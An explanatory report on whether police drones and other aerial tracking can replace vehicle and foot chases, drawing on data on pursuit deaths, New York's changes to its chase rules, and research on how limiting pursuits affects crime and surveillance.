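# Tracking Instead of Chasing: Drones, Aerial Surveillance and Police Confrontation

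## What does it mean to track a person instead of confronting them?

Tracking, in police work, means following the location of a known person or vehicle over time without closing in. Confrontation, its opposite, is any moment when officers physically close in on a person, whether in a pursuit (an attempt by officers in vehicles to stop a driver who is knowingly fleeing), a foot chase, a stop, or an arrival at a scene. American police have followed suspects from helicopters for decades, and small drones now let ordinary city departments track suspects from the air. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies held the federal waivers needed to send drones to emergency calls from a remote desk, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

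One such call came from Palm Springs, California, on June 26, 2026. A police sergeant saw a 15-year-old on an electric motorcycle popping wheelies in traffic and spinning circles at a downtown intersection. Police said he was trying "to bait officers into a pursuit." Instead of chasing him, officers kept their patrol cars out of sight while a drone followed him into neighboring Cathedral City. When he got off the bike at a park, officers moved in and arrested him after a brief scuffle. Police said he then shattered a patrol car window from the back seat, which added felony vandalism to the allegations of reckless driving and resisting an officer. The department posted the drone video on July 8, and the story spread beyond the region, as Fry reported in *Teen tries to bait Calif. officers into pursuit* (2026).

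Lieutenant William Hutchinson of the Palm Springs police explained why officers held back in an interview quoted by DroneXL (2026), a trade site enthusiastic about police drones: "We didn't pursue him because we didn't want to endanger other motorists." That is a good reason. But by Hutchinson's own account, the boy kept riding recklessly through the city while an operator watched, so tracking spared the public the added danger of a chase without reducing the danger the rider was creating. Officers still had to physically arrest him, though they chose to do it in a park rather than on a street full of cars. Nearly all of this comes from the police, including the claim about what the boy wanted.

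Police have several tools for tracking. A helicopter crew keeps a suspect in view and radios the position to officers on the ground. A GPS tag is a location transmitter that officers attach to a fleeing vehicle, usually by firing it from a patrol car. A drone streams video to an operator who may be miles away. In a drone-as-first-responder (DFR) program, the drone launches from a rooftop dock toward an emergency call, often before any officer sets out. A license plate reader is a camera that logs the plate, place and time of every passing vehicle. A wide-area camera plane circles over a city and records all of it continuously, so analysts can trace movements forwards or backwards in time.

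Officers use a helicopter or a fired tag to track somebody they already suspect. Plate readers and camera planes record everybody, and the police decide later whom to look up. A drone can work either way, depending on what its operator films on the way to a call and what the department keeps.

### Chase, let go, or track

When someone flees, an officer can chase, let the person go, or track now and arrest later. Recent California cases involving teenagers on electric motorcycles include an example of each.

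In the spring of 2026, half a dozen sheriff's patrol cars and a helicopter chased a teenager on an electric dirt bike in Oceanside. Deputies allege that he rode faster than 50 miles an hour, ran red lights and knocked a deputy off a motorcycle. He briefly got away before the helicopter found him again, and no injuries were reported (Harter, *Electric Dirt Bike Chase Ends After Suspect Knocks Down Calif. Motorcycle Deputy*). In Monterey, a 15-year-old on a similar machine nearly hit a pedestrian, rode through a busy plaza past officers signaling or shouting at him to stop, and escaped. Detectives then identified him, and on February 12, 2025 they served a search warrant at a house and seized the motorcycle (Monterey Police Department, 2025). Palm Springs is the example of tracking.

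The Monterey case shows that police can let a rider go and still follow up later, whereas advocates of drones tend to treat letting go as doing nothing. DroneXL argued that letting the Palm Springs rider leave would have taught every other teenager "that nothing happens," and that the drone spared the department a bad choice between that lesson and a dangerous chase. Sometimes nothing does happen, but if detectives can identify a rider afterwards, police may visit the rider's home without having used a drone. In such cases, a drone saves some detective work and perhaps a few days.

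The benefit of tracking depends on what the officer would have done otherwise. If the officer would have chased the suspect, tracking removes the risk of a crash that could hurt the suspect, the officers or anyone else on the road. If the officer would have let the suspect go, there was no chase to prevent, but tracking can still lead to an arrest, a recovered car and possibly some deterrence. Those gains may well be worth having, but they add a confrontation, because officers now go and arrest someone who would otherwise have gone home.

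Hutchinson's remark doesn't settle whether tracking replaced a chase in Palm Springs. A department that thinks a chase too dangerous may have been about to chase before finding a better option, or it may never have intended to chase. Many police rules now favor restraint. Under the UC Santa Cruz Police Department's *Vehicle Pursuits* manual, catching a suspect immediately is generally not more important than the safety of the public and officers. The LAPD's *Special Order No. 5* (2025) bars officers from starting a pursuit over an infraction alone. A 2023 US Justice Department guide, quoted in the San Francisco Department of Police Accountability's *Table Summarizing Vehicle Pursuit Policies in Big Cities* (2024), offers departments the option of limiting pursuits to specific situations such as violent felonies.

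The stricter a city's limits on police chases, the fewer injuries tracking can prevent. Once a city has forbidden its officers to chase a driver who ran a red light, a drone that follows him replaces a decision to let him go. But the city may plausibly have been willing to adopt the strict rule only because it had the drone. In that case tracking deserves some credit for the chases that no longer happen, even though no particular flight replaced a particular chase. When a department changes its rules and buys drones at around the same time, the two effects are very hard to separate.

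### What supporters and critics claim

New York Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch has made the clearest official statement of the supporters' case. On January 15, 2025, she restricted pursuits to felonies and violent misdemeanors, and said that modern policing tools let officers catch criminals more safely than before, "making many pursuits unnecessary." The NYPD (2025) announcement gave the number of pursuits in the previous year, about a quarter of which ended in a collision, property damage or physical harm, but did not estimate how many the tools could replace, and Tisch did not say which tools she meant.

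*Can Drones Replace High-Speed Police Pursuits?* (McNabb, 2026) quotes Blake Resnick, who runs the drone manufacturer BRINC, as saying that a drone can reach "the desired end state without risking any lives." On this account, officers could slow down or drop out altogether because they would no longer need to stay close to keep the suspect in sight. Resnick has a commercial interest in this claim, and BRINC's advertising leaves unclear whether the drone would replace patrol cars or join them. The company's announcement describes its new model as "enabling advanced operations like vehicle pursuits." San Francisco's Proposition E, a 2024 ballot measure, had the same ambiguity. It proposed drones "along with or in lieu of" vehicle pursuits, in the words of CalMatters.

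Police departments make the same argument about other confrontations. The Palm Springs Police Department, on its *Drone Program* page, says drones let it monitor people suspected of serious crimes "before potentially dangerous face-to-face contact is required." Police in Meridian, Idaho, promised "safer outcomes for offenders," arguing that foot chases are more dangerous, as Firehouse reported in *Meridian, ID, to Roll Out Drone as a First Responder Program*. According to DroneLife (2026), officers use less force when they know what to expect, because fear and surprise cause many bad decisions. The argument has found a receptive audience since a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Concern about excessive force and officer safety has increased demand for technology that reduces direct encounters, according to Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops*.

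Critics mostly do not dispute that a drone is safer than a car chase, but they worry about surveillance of people the police aren't chasing. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), warned in 2023 that drone-as-first-responder programs could bring "pervasive, suspicionless, mass aerial surveillance" (The Marshall Project, 2023). In The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*, Beryl Lipton, a researcher at EFF, says that "first responder" is mainly a more palatable label and that "in practice it is plain old surveillance."

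Some of this is prediction, since Stanley was describing where the programs might lead and some agencies have not yet used their federal waivers to fly. But critics can also point to actual flights. An ACLU paper found that departments had sent drones to reports of loud music, a water leak and someone bouncing a ball against a garage, according to StateScoop's *‘Drones as first responders’ programs need guardrails, says ACLU*. In July 2026 reporters published an investigation of hours of San Francisco police drone video that had leaked onto the open internet. The Appeal described footage of two men parking a car before joining a basketball game, and of a young person in headphones alone on a roof, whom a drone filmed while responding to a report of a prowler.

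### Substitute, complement and net-widening

Three terms help specify what would count as evidence for either side. Tracking is a substitute if it replaces confrontations, and a complement if police add it to confrontations or if it makes more of them possible. Net-widening, a term from criminology, means applying a milder measure to people the authorities would otherwise have left alone.

In a hypothetical town, 100 drivers flee from the police each year. Officers chase 40 of them and let 60 go. One chase in five ends in a crash, so there are 8 crashes a year. The town then buys drones. In the first year, operators follow 30 fleeing drivers until they park, and officers arrest all 30 without a chase.

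| | Chased | Let go | Tracked | Crashes | Others watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drones | 40 | 60 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Substitute | 10 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Complement | 40 | 30 | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Complement, with more chases | 50 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Substitute plus net-widening | 10 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 300 |

If the 30 tracked drivers are people whom officers would have chased, chases fall to 10 and the town avoids 6 crashes. If officers would have let them go, the number of crashes stays the same and there are 30 more arrests. Supervisors might also approve chases they used to refuse, because an aircraft overhead makes a chase feel safer, and then crashes rise to 10. In the last row, the drones replace chases but also answer 300 calls about noise or loiterers that the town would never have sent an officer to.

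In all four years with drones, the police chief could truthfully announce, "Drones helped us catch 30 fleeing drivers without a single chase." A collection of successful arrests, however long, is therefore weak evidence that drones reduce chases. A better measure is the total number of chases before and after drones were introduced, ideally with the pursuit rules unchanged. The last row also shows that supporters and critics can both be right, because supporters are counting crashes and critics are counting people.

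Whether net-widening is bad depends on who ends up in the net. Strictly speaking, the net also includes the drivers whom officers used to let go, at least those whom detectives would never have found. Few people will feel sorry for them. The 300 are a harder case, though a resident who called about a prowler may be delighted to get a response.

Police departments rarely publish the figures a table like this requires, but Palm Springs has published more than most. The regional center that worked on the case of the boy on the motorcycle assisted with more than 400 incidents in its first three months and contributed to more than 20 arrests, by the department's count in NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Springs Police Real-Time Intelligence Hub Responds to Over 400 Incidents* (2026). That is roughly one arrest for every twenty incidents. The center's drones made 2,011 logged flights between September 4,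 2025 and September 2, 2026, according to AH Datalytics' *Coachella Valley RTIC, CA*, which republishes the public log. Of the 50 latest flights, one was to look for a vehicle linked to a felony, and none had a fleeing driver as its logged purpose. Most were for suspicious persons, trespassing, disturbances, crashes, fires and welfare checks. Nine were for "extra patrol," all along the CV Link, a local path for walkers and cyclists.

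Those nine flights seem to conflict with Hutchinson's statement to residents before the program began that flights would be "incident driven" and "not used for random surveillance," as Jreij reported in *Inside look at PSPD drone technology and future drone first responder plans*. A specific complaint may have prompted a patrol of a particular path, and each of the nine has a case number, so they don't prove that the promise was broken. But they look more like routine watching than responses to 911 calls. The log is also limited as evidence because agencies choose which flights to publish and write their own labels, as AH Datalytics explains in *About the data*.

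Drones also make up the smaller part of the center's surveillance. The city has 215 plate readers and other cameras, which detected 457,440 vehicles in 30 days, according to The Palm Springs Post's *Human Rights Commission examines Palm Springs police drone and AI tech*. Hutchinson told the commission that drones fly to calls with the camera on the horizon, away from streets and backyards, and that the camera tilts down "right away" if someone is reported to have fled a vehicle. He also described monthly audits and a rule that officers must enter a reason and a case number before searching certain plate data. The commissioners unanimously approved of the system and said it made them feel safer.

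## How many people do police chases kill and injure?

Police pursuits killed 577 people in the US in 2022, 40 percent more than in 2019 and more than in any earlier year on record, according to Scripps News' *Police chase deaths reach record highs in the US, new data shows*. That is about 1.4 percent of the 42,721 US road deaths that year reported in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Quick Facts 2024*.

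### The federal count

The 577 comes from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), NHTSA's register of fatal crashes. States supply the data from police crash reports, death certificates and medical records, and the register covers anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road. It records police pursuits in a yes-or-no field, which leaves no way to judge how far the chase contributed to the crash, as Jeff Asher points out in *New Research Highlights the Cost of Police Pursuits*.

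In *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023*, Hendrix, Martin and colleagues (2026) counted 5,425 fatal pursuit crashes and 6,352 deaths in this register, an average of 423 deaths a year. The annual number of fatal crashes ranged from 280 in 2011 to 496 in 2022. Seventy percent of the crashes happened at night, and police documented speeding in 77 percent.

To separate the trend from growth in population and traffic, the researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The model adjusted for region, road type, time of day and several other factors, and measured deaths relative to population and total crashes. On that basis, deaths rose 2 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 3 percent. Compounded from 2009 to 2023, that is an increase of about a third, with a plausible range of 15 to 50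 percent. After the same adjustments, the death rate in the South was more than four times the rate in the Northeast.

Starting the series in 2009 slightly exaggerates the rise, because deaths were near a low point then. They had topped 400 in both 2006 and 2007 before falling, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2017), the Justice Department's statistical agency. Over a longer period the rise is gentler. Hendrix and colleagues cite an older study that found an average of 323 deaths a year from 1982 to 2004, compared with 423 in their own data. The US population grew by roughly a quarter between the midpoints of the two periods, which accounts for most of that difference. The jump after 2019 is much too steep for population growth to explain. Fatal pursuit crashes peaked in 2022 and fell in 2023, but Asher still found a large increase over the last few years in federal data through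 2024.

### Deaths the federal count leaves out

Gollan and Neilson (2024), reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle, filed more than 70 public records requests, searched news stories and court records, and merged what they found with the federal data. They identified at least 3,336 people who died because of pursuits from 2017 through 2022. Of those who died by the end of 2021, 662 were missing from the federal pursuit data.

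NHTSA leaves some of these deaths out of FARS on purpose. It told the reporters that FARS is a census of unintentional crashes, so it excludes deaths that result from an officer deliberately ramming a car. But the Chronicle also found hundreds of missing deaths that this rule did not explain. Some were missing because of gaps in reporting, and the reasons for others are unknown.

Bather and Goodman reused the Chronicle's database for *National and Regional Trends in Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US* (2024), but dropped 332 records from 2022 as incomplete. That leaves 3,004 deaths for 2017 through 2021, and the federal pursuit data lacked 22 percent of them. The Chronicle's own total is also too low, because it has only 332 records for 2022, when NHTSA recorded 577 deaths. Using the federal number for that year brings the six-year total to about 3,600. Even that is probably an undercount,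 since Neilson told The Journalist's Resource that some pursuits leave no news story, court case or police report. After the Chronicle's series came out, members of Congress asked the attorney general and the two federal agencies for an accurate count, according to IRE's *Counting the dead* (2025).

With an undercount this large, the increase in recorded deaths could simply reflect better recording of pursuits, as one of Asher's readers suggested to him. Hendrix and colleagues argue that uniform federal definitions remove this bias, but concede that police reports may omit or misclassify pursuits. If FARS had captured 78 percent of deaths at the start of their series and all of them by the end, the count would have risen by 28 percent with no change in the true number of deaths, which is nearly the whole increase they found.

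There is no sign of an improvement on that scale, and the deliberate exclusions alone would prevent a complete count. The Chronicle's numbers also rise, from about 542 deaths a year in 2017 through 2019 to at least 689 a year in 2020 and 2021. Its reporters collected the data for all those years in one project, so gradual improvement in federal paperwork is an unlikely cause, although their database includes the federal records. Bather and Goodman calculated a rise of about 10 percent a year from the same database, but their estimate deserves little weight because their total for five years is larger than the Chronicle's for six. They apparently counted people who died in the same crash more than once. The jump around 2020 looks real, and better reporting may explain part of the slower 2 percent trend.

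### Who dies

According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 7,090 people died in pursuit crashes from 1996 through 2015. Of those, 65 percent were in the vehicle that police were chasing, and only about 1 percent were in a police car. Roughly a third were bystanders; 29 percent were in a vehicle that had nothing to do with the chase, and 4 percent were pedestrians, cyclists or others outside a vehicle.

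Hendrix and colleagues classify 95 percent of the dead as "occupants," but that category covers people in any motor vehicle, including bystanders such as a family hit at an intersection. The Chronicle found a lower share of bystanders, 551 of 3,336 deaths, or 17 percent. That count is a minimum, and the reporters examined only about 2,000 of the deaths in detail, which probably explains much of the gap.

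Two of the 551 were Philip and Precious Nievas, a brother and sister aged 22 and 25 who were driving home from work in San Jose in April 2021. A Honda that a sheriff's deputy had tried to stop ran a red light and hit their car at 97 miles an hour. The deputy first said he had tried to stop the driver for changing lanes and making a U-turn without signaling. According to court documents, the deputy's dash camera showed that the driver had signaled, and the deputy later said the reason was speeding.

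Passengers are harder to classify, because they may have had no say in the decision to flee. In April 2026 a car fleeing a state trooper in Alabama hit a tree, killing the driver and three passengers, one of them a 17-year-old (KSL's *Police car chases result in 8 deaths around US*). Passengers and bystanders made up about half of the 54 or more people who died in Minnesota pursuits from 2017 to 2022, according to News From The States' *Dozens of Minnesotans have been killed in high speed police chases*. Nationally, by the Chronicle's count, Black people die in chases at 4 times the rate of white people, and Latinos at 1.5 times.

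Police chases rarely kill officers, but they do injure them. The Chronicle found at least 15 officer deaths in six years. In Pennsylvania, which requires every department to report its pursuits, 56 of the 332 people injured in 2024 were police, according to the Pennsylvania State Police's *Pennsylvania Police Pursuits Annual Report*. Nationwide, chases injured more than 52,600 people from 2017 through 2021, or about 17 for every death, according to government estimates cited by Gollan and Neilson.

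### The risk in a single chase

The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates that state and local police conducted 68,000 pursuits in 2012. FARS recorded 351 pursuit deaths that year, or one per 194 pursuits. Using the 1996–2015 average of 355 deaths a year barely changes the rate, to about one per 190. Several other sources of error matter more.

The most obvious problem is that FARS undercounts deaths. If it missed 22 percent of them in 2012, as it did a few years later, the actual number was about 450, or one death per 150 pursuits.

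The number of chases is also uncertain. It comes from a survey that 86 percent of agencies answered, and 84 percent of those gave a number of pursuits. Statisticians estimated the rest from the size of each force. Sampling error is small, around 1,800 either way on an estimate of 40,000 for local departments. Definitions probably matter more, since one department may count a driver who speeds off for ten seconds and gives up, while another may not. The survey also excluded federal, campus and park police, but FARS includes deaths from their chases, so the calculated death rate per chase is slightly too high.

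State records suggest that 68,000 pursuits a year is too low for recent years. Police reported 11,985 pursuits in California in 2022 (California Highway Patrol, 2023), about 2,800 in Minnesota that year and 2,863 in Pennsylvania in 2024. Those states hold about a sixth of the US population. If police elsewhere chased at the same rate, the national total would be roughly 100,000. The 577 deaths in 2022 would then mean one death per 173 pursuits, or about one per 135 after correcting for uncounted deaths. A reasonable estimate is one death per 130 to 200 pursuits.

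At that rate, the hypothetical town with 40 chases a year would see a death every three to five years. If drones replaced 30 of those chases, they would save one life every four to seven years. A single city can't show within a few years that tracking saves lives, because too few people die there to measure a change. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure. The Bureau also analyzed a database of 5,568 pursuits that 115 agencies reported voluntarily. Fifteen percent ended in a collision, and there were two serious injuries and ten minor ones per 100 pursuits. Fifty-seven percent of the pursuits lasted three minutes or less, which leaves a helicopter or drone little time to arrive.

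Police forces vary widely around the average. The table compares the national estimate with state records, including the Maryland State Police's *Vehicle Pursuits 2025 Analysis* (2026), Arkansas newspaper data relayed by Carscoops (2026), and *How state patrol pursuits endanger Georgians*, an Atlanta Journal-Constitution investigation of the Georgia State Patrol by Burns and Price (2024). The last column counts pursuits in which somebody crashed, except in Maryland, where it counts only those ended by a collision.

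| Police force and period | Pursuits | Deaths | Pursuits per death | Share with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US state and local police, 2012 | 68,000 | 351 | 194 | not known |
| California, all agencies, 2022 | 11,985 | 34 | 353 | 19% |
| Pennsylvania, all agencies, 2024 | 2,863 | 16 | 179 | 28% |
| Georgia State Patrol, five years | 6,700 | 63 | 106 | over 50% |
| Arkansas State Police, 2016–2025 | 4,710 | 27 | 174 | not known |
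| Arkansas State Police, 2025 | 432 | 7 | 62 | not known |
| Maryland State Police, 2023–2025 | 149 | 0 | none died | 18% |

Maryland troopers may chase only for a felony, a hit-and-run with injury or death, or reckless driving that began before the trooper got involved. They made 52 pursuits in 2025, and nobody died. Arkansas troopers made 432 that year, and seven people died, three of them passengers. In more than half of their chases, Arkansas troopers used the PIT maneuver, in which an officer nudges the rear of a fleeing car to make it spin out.

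Maryland recorded no deaths in 149 pursuits over three years, which would happen almost half the time at the national death rate. Its collision rate is about the same as California's. Maryland's rules plausibly keep the number of chases small, but the data can't establish that each chase is safer. Arkansas's seven deaths in 2025 are well above the two or three that its ten-year rate would predict, but that was the worst year of the ten, and the state's rate over the decade is close to the national one. Georgia is the clearest outlier, with a death rate well above the national estimate across thousands of pursuits.

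Police chases kill far fewer people in England and Wales than in the US. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, counted 11 pursuit-related deaths in 2025/26, down from 18 the year before and a peak of 36 in 2021/22. Of the 11, six were fleeing drivers, two were their passengers, two were pedestrians and one was riding an unrelated moped, according to the IOPC's *Road traffic fatalities*. The eleven-year average is 21 deaths a year, which relative to population is about a quarter of the US rate in the FARS data. The British definition is also broader, because it includes cases where officers had only begun to follow a car or had already lost sight of it. The IOPC doesn't say how many pursuits there were, so the lower death rate could be due to safer chases or fewer of them.

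Two other people in Britain died that year after police held back. A motorcyclist sped away from a police car that was on its way to a different incident, apparently believing the officer wanted to stop him. The officer decided not to pursue, and the rider crashed soon afterwards. In the other case, officers without pursuit training turned off their lights and slowed down after a car fled, and the driver ended up in a ditch and later died. The IOPC classes neither death as pursuit-related. Asher describes an American case in which police briefly chased a shoplifter, who then drove erratically for several miles and killed two teenagers. Some people who flee will crash even if nobody is behind them, so a quieter method would not have prevented every death in the pursuit figures.

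### What the chases are for

Most pursuits begin with a traffic offense. In the 115-agency database, 69 percent did, including 16 percent for speeding, 13 percent for reckless driving and 12 percent for suspected drunk driving. Only 9 percent began with a suspected violent felony. These agencies volunteered their data and may not be typical, but other records look similar. Half of Minnesota's pursuits in 2022 were for traffic violations, and about 6 percent involved a suspected felony.

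Fatal chases follow the same pattern. Of the 1,877 deaths whose circumstances the Chronicle reviewed, 1,562 came from pursuits over traffic infractions, nonviolent crimes or no crime at all. According to the reporters, people mostly fled because they had a suspended license, were on probation or were afraid of the police, though police sometimes suspect that anyone who runs is hiding something worse.

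A chase over a traffic offense is less dangerous than a chase over a serious crime. In Pennsylvania in 2024, 23 percent of pursuits for ordinary traffic offenses involved a crash, compared with 42 percent of those for felonies. But traffic pursuits were so much more common that 341 of them involved crashes, compared with 161 felony pursuits. If police had pursued only suspected felons, they would have avoided up to 647 of the year's 808 pursuits with crashes, assuming that none of the drivers they let go crashed anyway. Police would still have arrested some of those drivers later, as they did after 365 of the 1,527 pursuits in which they failed to catch the driver during the chase. Air support ended only three of the year's 2,863 pursuits.

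A city can therefore avoid most of these crashes with a stricter rule, without buying any aircraft. Tracking would help more in the chases that a strict rule would still allow. In April 2026, police in Pomona, California, were pursuing a domestic violence suspect when his car hit another and killed the couple inside, who were days from the birth of their child. Few departments would want to let such a suspect go, so a safe way to follow him would have been very valuable.

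### Foot pursuits

Much less is known about foot pursuits, where the worry is that an officer who chases someone alone, out of breath and without cover, may end up shooting them. The federal survey behind the 68,000 estimate asked agencies how many vehicle pursuits they had made, but its questions about foot pursuits covered only written policies. In 2013, 17 percent of local departments had a written foot pursuit policy, while 97 percent had one for vehicle pursuits. Of the departments with a foot pursuit policy, 58 percent barred officers from chasing alone and 54 percent from chasing someone they believed had a gun, which suggests that police chiefs saw a danger.

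These data cannot show, even roughly, how often foot pursuits precede police shootings. That would require records of police shootings that consistently note whether a foot chase came first. Even if a large share of shootings followed foot chases, that would not establish that the chases are especially dangerous, since officers may chase thousands of people on foot for every one they shoot. Measuring the danger would also require counting the chases that ended with an arrest or with the person getting away. Police in Meridian, Idaho, may well be right that drones will spare people dangerous foot chases, but there is no national baseline for measuring the improvement.

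## What happens to crime and fleeing when police chase less?

A rule against chasing over traffic offenses would prevent most pursuit crashes, unless it also led many more drivers to flee. If police can let drivers go without much harm to public safety, tracking mainly adds arrests. But if letting drivers go encourages others to flee or leaves car thieves at large, a strict rule will be hard to keep, and a safe way to follow drivers might make it workable.

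### New York's surge and reversal

The best evidence comes from New York City, where police abruptly increased their chases and then abruptly cut them two years later. The City (2023), a local news site, counted 851 chases in 911 data from January 2018 through March 2023, 42 percent of them in the last four months. Chases averaged about eight a month through November 2022 and about 90 a month after that. Police made 227 chases in January 2024, according to ABC News' *NYPD changes policy on high-speed chases after injuries, damage and death*.

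Department leaders did this without loosening the written rules. Two police sources told The City that the shift was deliberate but unofficial. The *BXDA Report of Investigation into Shooting of Luis Manuel Monsanto* notes that the patrol guide had become more conservative a few months earlier, after a police shooting in the Bronx. According to *NYPD Prepares for Restrictive Changes to Pursuit Policy*, the department said officers were going after "ghost cars," vehicles with fake plates that criminals often use. CBS News' *NYPD changes its policy on high-speed chases* attributed the increase in chases to a crackdown on illegal scooters. John Chell, then the chief of patrol, told reporters in July 2023 that "those days are over" for people who thought they could take off on the police. A memo the next month made the practice official, allowing chases over nonviolent crimes unless the risk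 to officers and the public outweighed the danger of leaving the suspect free.

The NYPD counted 2,278 pursuits in 2024, and 67 percent began when a driver fled a traffic stop. That year a driver police were chasing killed Juanita Vidal in Brooklyn and left her daughter Jessica with a collapsed lung and broken ribs. In August 2026 Jessica Vidal sued the city and the officers, blaming the department's aggressive approach to chases, according to Feuerherd's *Lawsuit says Adams-era NYPD chase policy led to fatal Bushwick crash* (2026). The city called the death a tragic loss and said it would review the claims.

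Commissioner Tisch's stricter rule, which took effect on February 1, 2025, limited chases to felonies and violent misdemeanors, protected officers from discipline if they broke off a chase for safety reasons, and required monthly reviews. Chell, by then the chief of department, endorsed it. In the first month police made 37 chases, down from 242 in the same period a year earlier, according to department figures in Streetsblog NYC (2025). Collisions fell less steeply, from 50 to 15, so about two in five chases ended in a collision, twice the earlier share. One month is not much data, but the same pattern appears in Pennsylvania's records, where felony chases ended in crashes more often than chases over traffic offenses.

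### What Hall and Nix found

John Hall and Justin Nix, a criminologist at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, used both changes to test what the extra chases had achieved. They posted their paper, *Fast and Spurious*, in March 2026 and have since published it in a journal. They compared collisions, robberies and gun violence in city records before and after each change, allowing for national trends. The design's main strength is the reversal. If chasing suppresses crime, crime should fall when chases multiply and rise again when they stop. A fall after December 2022 could have many causes, but an unrelated trend would have to turn at both moments to produce the same pattern.

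Collisions did turn at both moments. Monthly pursuits rose from about 8 to more than 160, and collisions rose in proportion, then dropped sharply when the new rule cut pursuits by about three-quarters, according to passages that Asher quotes. The published version puts the cost of the surge at about 675 extra collisions, 355 injuries and seven deaths, as Sussman (2026) reported in *NYPD's Dangerous Increase In High-Speed Pursuits Did Not Decrease Crime*. About a third of the people whom these chases injured or killed were other drivers or pedestrians, Nix told Sussman. Robberies, shootings and gunfire complaints did not clearly fall during the surge and did not rise after it, according to Pattison-Gordon (2026), in Governing's *When Are Police Chases Worth It?*

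More pursuits would be expected to bring more pursuit-related collisions, so the size of the increase is more informative than the fact that they rose. Hall and Nix's estimate of deaths looks low, because Sussman reports that around a dozen of the 2024 pursuits were fatal, more than Hall and Nix attribute to the whole surge. That is about one fatal pursuit in 190, very close to the national rate for deaths.

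The finding about crime is weaker than it sounds. New York had a little under 400 murders a year in 2023 and 2024, so the extra chases would have offset seven deaths by preventing about 1 percent of the murders in those two years. An effect that small would disappear in ordinary month-to-month variation. Hall and Nix also put a dollar value on the injuries and property damage, and concluded that the drop in crime was far too small for the city to break even. That is a fair summary of what they could detect, but it doesn't rule out a benefit too small for them to detect.

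Hall and Nix also chose outcomes that chases over traffic stops would affect only indirectly. If chasing deters anything, it should first deter fleeing, and perhaps car theft. They tested neither, and one of Asher's readers pointed out that they also left out arrests and convictions. Any other changes the department made in early 2025 could also have hidden a rise in crime. Still, their advice that agencies "should require affirmative evidence of crime-prevention benefits before expanding pursuit authority" seems right, since chases in New York certainly led to crashes and their benefits were uncertain.

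### The case for chasing

Supporters of chases can accept that any single chase over a traffic ticket may do more harm than good and still object to a policy of chasing less, because drivers learn what the policy is. If everyone knows that officers back off after a few blocks, fleeing becomes the sensible choice for anyone with a suspended license, an outstanding warrant or a gun in the car. More people flee, and each of them drives dangerously until the police give up. Police also lose the arrests that begin as ordinary stops, because an officer cannot discover that a driver is wanted for robbery if the driver never pulls over.

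Asher's reader compared the problem to fare beating on the subway. It makes no sense to chase one person over a $3 fare, but if nobody ever gets chased, everybody may stop paying. On this view, chasing is useful mainly because drivers who expect a chase pull over, and those drivers don't appear in pursuit records.

Enough extra fleeing could cancel the gain from a strict rule against chasing. In the hypothetical town, 100 drivers flee each year and officers chase 40 of them, causing 8 crashes. Some of the 60 drivers who are not chased will also crash. If 2 percent of them do, the town has about 9 crashes in all. If it then stopped chasing altogether, the number of fleeing drivers would have to rise from 100 to 460 before crashes returned to that level. If 5 percent of unchased drivers crash, the break-even point is 220 drivers, and at 10 percent it is 140.

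The argument therefore depends heavily on how people drive once the police drop back. Pattison-Gordon reports that in research by the Police Executive Research Forum, a police policy organization, 75 percent of offenders said they would slow down. People are not very reliable about what they would do in a hypothetical chase, and if a quarter of fleeing drivers keep speeding, a crash rate of 5 percent is easy to imagine. Even then, fleeing would have to more than double to cancel out the reduction in crashes. This calculation leaves out any crimes the drivers go on to commit.

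Deterrence also requires drivers to weigh the odds. The research that Sussman summarizes describes the people who flee as overwhelmingly young, male, intoxicated and unlicensed, a group not known for weighing risks carefully. Some people even want a chase. In November 2023, almost a year into New York's surge, street racers were baiting police into 100-mph pursuits to post the videos, officials said in Police Magazine's *Racers Baiting NYPD Officers into High-Speed Pursuits for Online Videos* (2023). Officers who stayed out of sight would have made fleeing less exciting for these racers, and for the boy in Palm Springs if the police were right about him.

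A chase is also an unreliable threat. About 30 percent of pursuits end without an arrest, according to research cited by Sussman, and in Pennsylvania more than half of the drivers got away during the chase. In principle, a drone that nearly always found the driver could deter better than a patrol car that often loses him. Asher's reader, who worried about strict rules, saw no problem with letting a driver go if a drone can follow him home.

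### Places that changed their rules

New York's experience can't settle whether chasing less increases crime or fleeing, because the city is an unusual place to flee by car. Traffic is heavy, many offenders don't drive, and police have so many cameras that they can more easily let a driver go. Even at its peak, New York also chased much less than other cities. Its police made 2,278 pursuits in 2024, or about 27 per 100,000 residents, while Milwaukee police made 940 in 2018, or nearly 160 per 100,000. A city that has always chased rarely may lose little deterrence by chasing less.

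The strongest evidence that chasing less increases crime comes from Washington State. House Bill 1054, which took effect in July 2021, banned most pursuits statewide, including those over property crimes. A study in the doctoral dissertation *The economics of crime deterrence* estimates the law's effects by comparing Washington with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that resembled Washington before the law. Car thefts rose sharply in the real Washington and stayed high. The analysis accounts for the two most obvious alternative explanations, the pandemic and the nationwide wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts.

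But a synthetic control cannot separate the pursuit law's effect from that of anything else particular to Washington after July 2021, and a new state law restricting police use of force took effect that same month. Officers who felt less able to detain people may have made fewer arrests even without a change in the pursuit rules. Even so, the rise deserves to be taken seriously because it was sharp and sustained, and was in the crime a chase ban would most plausibly encourage.

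The study also found no change in Washington's traffic deaths, but the ban may still have saved lives. Pursuits account for only about 1 percent of road deaths nationally, so even a ban that prevented every pursuit death would barely change the total.

The dissertation's other study covers US cities that limited chases to violent felonies. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change in each city with the change over the same period in cities that had not adopted such a rule. Fatal pursuit crashes fell, and vehicle theft did not change overall, though the effect seems to have varied by city. One explanation offered for the contrast with Washington is that the state law removed officers' discretion entirely. Publicity may have mattered too, since car thieves are more likely to have heard of a statewide ban that politicians debated for years than of a rule in a city's police manual.

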